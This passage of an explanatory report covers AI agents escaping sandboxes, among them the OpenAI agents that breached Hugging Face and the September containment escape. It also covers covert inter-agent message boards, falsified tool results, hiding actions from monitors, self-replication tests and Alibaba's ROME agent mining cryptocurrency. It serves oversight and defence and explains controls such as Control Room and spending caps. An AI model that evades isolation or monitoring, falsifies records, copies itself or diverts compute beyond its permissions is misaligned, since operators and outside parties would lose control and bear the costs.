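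The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. METR found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all apparently small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report resolves the difference. Either way, an operator should keep the records used for oversight outside any machine the agent could take over.

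OpenAI chose the dates METR's investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report indicates. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran that model.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot". The attack was unusual, but the message boards were less so. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to create them since at least May, and METR notes similar reports about other companies' agents.

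### Other evaluations that summer

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during evaluations in which the testers' setup errors had weakened the boundary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs with internet access (about 8%). Those agents had permission to go online, so the problem was how they used that access. OpenAI later said that its incidents involving AISI were separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

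The three cases need different remedies. A trial connection before the run can expose a setup error, and an egress policy can limit what an agent does online, but neither would necessarily reveal that two sandboxes can exchange messages through an approved service.

### Why the case says little about product subagents

The Hugging Face incident doesn't show how often the subagents in a commercial product would behave this way. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist and collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual hacking filters. All of them had been told to break into software, and many had tasks that couldn't be done.

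In OpenAI's later tests, the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing its own safeguards and describes some of these experiments as preliminary.

The agents also weren't subagents of one manager, and they had separate tasks and no approved way to communicate. A product subagent that can report to its manager has less reason to look for a hidden channel. However, OpenAI believes its models learned to improvise such channels partly because it had trained them with an official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped them succeed. Training a model to delegate may therefore make it more likely to seek out agents it isn't supposed to contact.

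The weakness in the package service doesn't depend on the model. Some products share storage between agents on purpose, as Cursor does with the files in its Projects feature. An operator who wants to keep subagents apart has to list every service that more than one of them can change, including package stores and caches. Removing a shared password may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents found another way to leave messages two days after the rebuild. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would close that channel but require more storage and maintenance.

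### Containment, monitoring and two pauses

OpenAI first responded by adding isolation at every level. On 20 July, it required a microVM for every workload in the affected research environment, cut off outbound network access and blocked the package service, which it later removed from that environment. It now runs high-risk code in VM-based sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes share.

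OpenAI also expanded its use of AI models that monitor other models' reasoning and actions. Serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The pause rule may matter more than the extra alerts, because in June staff received an alert, found the message board and let the run continue.

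In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training runs stayed on hold longer, according to Fortune (2026).

These upgrades, made after the Hugging Face attack, were not enough to prevent another escape (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). On 20 September, a research model found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

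OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed training on 1 October, barred the models from the internet, and announced this on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

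During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its improved sandboxes. Some reached the internet, and some "found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries", according to OpenAI, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* reports that agents escaped from microVMs in one experiment and, in another, exchanged data through the processor hardware they shared, without a network connection or a shared file. OpenAI had asked for these attempts, so they don't show what the agents would do unprompted. For agents that must not communicate, separate physical servers would be safer than separate microVMs on one server.

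OpenAI now trains its models in what it calls an "offline world" instead of on the internet, with stored web pages, a search index and its own message board. Anthropic doubts that this approach can faithfully simulate complex web research, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026). It is also of little use to a product subagent that has to book a real flight.

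OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping agents. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* describes Control Room as a service that gives each research job its own identifier. The software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer, so staff or a monitoring model can halt a job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop until it is working again. Any job in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

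This control acts on the model, so it can stop even an agent whose loop can keep running after its VM is lost, such as Cursor's. Programs that the agent has already started elsewhere may keep running. How quickly the agent is stopped also depends on how soon the monitor notices a problem. If the September alert had triggered such a stop, the model would have run for less than 16 minutes after the breach instead of more than two and a half hours.

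## Agents that obtain compute themselves: agent-opened accounts, replication tests and the ROME training run

OpenAI can use Control Room to stop a model that runs on its own servers. But it can't delete a machine that an agent has rented from another company, and it may not know the machine exists. Some companies now let agents rent machines for their users. Agents can also take computing power (compute) without permission, though researchers have seen this mostly in tests.

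### Opening a cloud account for the user

To open a cloud account, a person normally fills in a form, enters a card number and copies an API token, a key that lets software use the account. Since 30 April 2026, an agent can do most of this under an arrangement between Cloudflare and the payments company Stripe. According to Cloudflare (2026), the agent can create an account, start a paid subscription, register a web address and put an application online.

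The agent uses a command-line program called Stripe Projects. Stripe's documentation lists more than 60 providers, including E2B and Daytona, so a manager could use the program to buy sandboxes for its subagents. A purchase goes through these steps:

1. The user signs in to Stripe. If this opens a browser window, Stripe's instructions tell the agent to stop until the user confirms that they have signed in.
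2. The user adds a payment method, which Stripe requires before any paid plan.
3. The agent searches the catalogue and picks a service. No person has to take part.
4. Stripe vouches for the user's identity. If the user has no Cloudflare account under that email address, Cloudflare creates one automatically. If they have one, they must approve the agent's access to it.
5. Someone accepts the provider's terms. Cloudflare says this has to be a person, but Stripe's program has an option that accepts them without asking.
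6. Stripe gives the provider a payment token, which lets it charge the user without showing the agent a card number.
7. The provider returns an API token, and the agent can start using the service.

Stripe's documentation recommends that users sign in, link the accounts and add a card in advance to avoid interruptions. The agent can then do the rest, including deciding what to buy through the setup the user approved.

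### A spending cap for each provider

Cloudflare says Stripe limits the agent to $100 a month per provider by default. Kernel, which sells cloud browsers through the same catalogue, says the default is often $50 and that charges above the limit fail.

Like a cap on each subagent, these limits don't cap total spending. According to Stripe's documentation, even its "global" limit applies to each provider separately, so a $100 limit allows $300 across three providers. Across 60 providers, it would allow $6,000. A user who wants to spend no more than $300 in total has to set a separate limit for each provider so that they add up to $300. Stripe introduced limits for individual providers partly to keep an agent from spending a whole budget on one of them.

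The agent may also be able to raise its own spending limit. One command in Stripe's *projects billing* sets the monthly cap, and it belongs to the same program the agent uses to buy services. The documentation mentions no separate approval for changing the cap, so a developer who relies on the cap should have the harness block that command.

Under Stripe's developer terms (2026), users are responsible for an agent's purchases even if they did not authorize or review them, or if a bug or hallucination caused them. The only exception is a technical error by Stripe.

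Stripe's program also saves the API token in a plain-text file in the project folder. The agent could use a sandbox provider's token to create machines directly, and a hijacked agent could send the token to an attacker. Removing a service through Stripe Projects shuts it down but leaves the saved credentials on the user's computer.

Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform* tells companies that build the service into their own products not to let a coding agent call the API directly. Instead, it recommends a safer arrangement in which their own server makes the call after checking that the user has the right to use the account. The server acts as the provisioner and can apply its own limits across all providers.

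### An hour without an account

In June 2026, Cloudflare began letting any agent put a program online for a short trial without signing up, as described in *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque. Cloudflare's software tells the agent about this option when it tries to publish something and isn't signed in. Cloudflare then creates a temporary account and gives the agent a link for its user. If nobody uses the link to claim the account within 60 minutes, Cloudflare deletes it.

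No one has to prove their identity or pay during that hour. The protection comes from the time limit and the short list of products in Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for agents* (2026), which includes small programs and databases but is of little use for a subagent that needs a desktop. Chatterjee and colleagues mention no limit on how many temporary accounts an agent may open one after another.

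They also explain the commercial reason for the feature. An agent that gets stuck at a sign-up page may take its work to another provider, so cloud companies lose business if they require a person to sign up. Competition therefore pushes them towards fewer checks.

### RepliBench: can an agent buy compute and copy itself?

In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. The model would have to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find a computer to run them on, install itself there and keep the copy running.

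Some tasks test whether a model can get compute by paying for it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions one that requires the agent to buy capacity from a cloud provider, and another that requires it to pass the identity checks that banks and payment companies use. All the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions.

The strongest model in the original tests was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, according to Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The score was pass@10, so one success in ten attempts was enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

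pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

This reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%. A high score therefore shows that a model can sometimes do a task, but not that it does so reliably. A single success may be enough for an agent that can keep trying, unless a failed attempt gets its account closed.

In December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on 11 of the 20 evaluations had risen from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

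AISI thought these models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete every stage in order without anyone noticing. For example, if an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6<sup>4</sup>).

These tests measured what models can do when asked. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that no model in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

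### A complete copy on a second machine

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence with agents that took compute instead of buying it. The researchers told each agent to break into a second computer and install a working language model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

| Model | Working copies, of runs without a refusal | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
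|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Opus 4.6 came out nine months after Opus 4, so the improvement was fast. However, the researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B rather than copy themselves, because only their developers hold their weights. The Qwen models did copy themselves, because anyone can download their weights. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, operated the desktops in most of Koh and colleagues' tests.

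The Qwen agents handed the copying to a subagent with a fresh context. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B failed most often at this handoff. It took full control of the second computer in 30 runs but started the subagent in only 15 of them, and nine of those produced a working copy.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a rented VM in Canada. It copied itself to a VM in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. It shows that a copy can make further copies, but a single successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often this would work.

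The researchers made the targets easy. Each had one deliberate flaw and none of the usual defences, and the agent knew its address. They stored the login details where real web applications rarely keep them, and the computers already had suitable graphics processors (GPUs). Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with enough GPU memory. Models newer than Opus 4.6 are now available, so the success rates probably understate what current agents could do on the same targets.

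### Copies inside the operator's own cluster

An agent may also replicate without leaving its operator's computers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which an agent looks after a service on a Kubernetes cluster. The instructions never mention replication, so the agent has to notice a problem such as heavy load and decide for itself to make copies.

In a related study, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent checked the service, worked out which program it was running as and copied itself using only its default permissions. Another agent was supposed to enlarge an existing group of copies but created a new group instead, so it replicated without completing its task. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in this study attempted to replicate.

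Adding copies is a normal response to heavy load, so these results are weak evidence about whether a model would try to escape. They do show that an agent with permission to create machines may create more without being asked. The operator can still count and delete the copies, and a quota would cap their number. Agent Sandbox goes further by leaving the Kubernetes access token out of its machines by default.

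### The ROME training run

The best-known case of an agent diverting compute without instructions comes from Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, a paper by a team working on the company's agent software, describes the training of ROME, a model for programming and other tasks that require tools. During reinforcement learning, ROME ran code in sandboxes and earned rewards for completing tasks.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than the training software. The firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital coins.

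The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations came back at irregular intervals over several runs, so they compared the alert times with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, they found that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

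The paper reports two especially serious actions. The agent opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone there control the server remotely. It also used GPUs assigned to training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

The researchers concluded that the behaviour was an "instrumental" side effect of reinforcement learning. An instrumental action helps achieve some other goal, but they don't say what goal mining would have served. Coins would not have helped the agent pass a programming test, and mining took capacity away from training.

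They also don't establish how often this happened, how much compute the agent diverted, whether it earned any coins or who controlled the outside computer. The published account includes no logs and no experiment that reproduces the incident. Its wording is also consistent with the agent having installed a malicious software package that did the mining, since the agent would still have started the steps that led to the traffic. The team matched alerts with logs, which is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the violations but much weaker evidence of why it took them.

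Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the case to wider attention in March 2026. The agent acted outside its intended sandbox and misused GPUs that Alibaba had already assigned to the training run. The researchers don't report that it copied itself or rented a new machine, so the headline suggests more independence than the paper describes.

A provisioner's quota would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't need an extra machine. *Let It Flow* says Alibaba's sandbox software can restrict each sandbox's network access, but doesn't say in its account of the incident whether those restrictions were active. Afterwards, the team created examples of safe behaviour for later training, which may make unsafe actions less likely. An egress policy can block the connections even if the agent still attempts them.

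### Why outside compute is harder to control

Alibaba could investigate ROME because it owned the servers, the firewall and the training records. If the agent had moved its work to a machine elsewhere, the firewall might have recorded the first connection but nothing that happened afterwards. The machine would not have counted towards the provisioner's quota, and it could have kept running after Alibaba shut down the training run.

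| How the agent gets compute | Who can see it in use | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the operator's provisioner | The operator | The operator |
| It opens an account through Stripe Projects | The user and the provider | The user or the provider |
| It diverts servers it already uses, as with ROME | The operator | The operator |
| It breaks into someone else's server | That server's owner, if they notice | The owner or the hosting company |

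The risk depends on where the model runs. An agent that runs on Claude might rent a machine and move its harness there, but it would still need Anthropic's servers for every decision, so Anthropic could stop it by refusing its requests. A copy of an open model such as Qwen doesn't depend on its developer's servers. Air and colleagues warn that "there is no single off switch" once such copies spread.

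Compute obtained outside the operator's system is in principle the more serious risk, because the operator can correct a mistake inside that system but may never learn of one outside it. There is little evidence that agents seek outside compute on their own. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts, the Palisade agents were following instructions, and ROME's agent stayed on Alibaba's hardware. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did run code on another company's servers, but they were looking for information about their test, not a place to run copies of themselves.

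AI developers have also given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues say that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds that trigger one level of its safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer delays releases. I think the Palisade results are a reason to reconsider those decisions, at least for models that can install a working copy of an open model when asked.

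### How far payment checks, detection and cost help

Payment and identity checks help stop an agent from opening an account on its own. Stripe ties each purchase to a signed-in user and reserves the right to verify that user's identity and suspend access. These checks don't help if a malicious web page hijacks an agent that already has permission to buy, because the user's identity and card are genuine. They also don't apply to an agent that breaks into a server. AISI found that obtaining money and compute was among the things models did best, although it tested them against simplified versions of these checks.

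Cloud companies can also look for unusual activity. In the ROME case, Alibaba's firewall detected mining from its recognizable traffic pattern. A copied language model is harder to spot. The Palisade agents moved about 119 GB of data for the larger Qwen model, but companies that work with AI routinely transfer files of that size. Each copy also took only 30 to 60 minutes to make, which Air and colleagues compare with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. Detection can be much faster, though. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents about two days after they first ran commands on its servers.

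The cost of GPUs limits agents that have to pay. Air and colleagues put the price of the single GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour, and the two GPUs for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at $5 to $8. Running one copy for a 30-day month would therefore cost:

| Model | Cost per month | Hours that $100 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | $720 to $1,440 | 50 to 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | $3,600 to $5,760 | 12.5 to 20 |

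With Stripe's default limit of $100, an agent could keep the smaller model running for two to four days at one provider. It could run the model longer by buying from several GPU providers, which is another reason to set a combined limit. If the agent breaks into a server, the server's owner pays, so the cost no longer restrains the agent.

Cost is a better defence against self-replication by the largest models. A leading company's model would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and running them may take specialized equipment that few servers have. It could install a smaller open model instead, as Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade tests. The copy would be less capable than the agent that made it, but this limit will offer less protection as small models improve.

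An operator can act before an agent reaches a seller or a vulnerable server. An egress policy can block the sign-up pages and APIs of cloud providers that the task doesn't need, and the provisioner can hold the tokens for any providers the task does need. If the agent has to browse the open web, a list of blocked sites will always miss some, so the operator should also keep payment methods and cloud tokens off the agent's machine and check every provider's bill for machines that the provisioner didn't create.
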